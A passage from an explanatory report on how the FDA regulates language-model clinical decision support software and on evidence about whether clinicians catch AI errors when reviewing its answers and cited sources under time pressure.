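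At an online meeting in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that software built on a language model can meet the fourth condition if professionals can review the basis for its advice. When asked how a developer could demonstrate this with users, the official said the agency had no specific recommendations on such tests. A developer can therefore publish its sources without measuring whether doctors catch errors by reading them, although the CORA results suggest that this measurement matters.

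Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. However, the FDA has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). An antibiotic dose for a child on dialysis might well count, while a routine medication review would not.

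The rules may change, since the FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The proposed approach would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This argument is strong when sources conflict, because a developer can inspect every passage the search returned, while a doctor may see only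 the ones the answer cites.

### Review under time pressure

There is good evidence that review helps. The physicians who used CORA fixed almost five wrong answers for each right one they gave up, and they resisted 23 of 25 wrong answers whose citations seemed irrelevant. The NHS clinician found mistakes in more than half of the model's outputs, including many that took knowledge of British prescribing to spot. AI can also check clinicians' work. Normand and colleagues cite a study of 39,849 visits to Nairobi clinics, where clinicians with a GPT-4o "safety net" in their record system made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

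One argument against relying on clinician review is that clinics rarely provide the conditions it needs. Wu and colleagues argue that checking every output is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable as AI produces more of them. The FDA says urgency worsens automation bias, but the only support it cites in its guidance is a 2004 conference paper. None of the trials described here compared physicians who had plenty of time with those who had little, so the size of the effect of time pressure is unknown.

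Giving reviewers more time might not be enough. Faulty advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than many doctors could spend on one AI answer. Having reviewers commit to their own answer first is sensible, but the CORA physicians did that and still gave up correct answers.

Reviewers could use their time better if software flagged which answers to examine. Suppose a pharmacy receives 100 AI answers a day and a thorough check of each takes four minutes. Checking them all would take 400 minutes, nearly a full working day. If a conflict registry flagged ten answers on which two sources disagree, a pharmacist could compare both passages for those ten in 40 minutes. The other 90 would still need some review, because comparing guidelines would not reveal that a particular patient is supposed to take two ramipril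 tablets.
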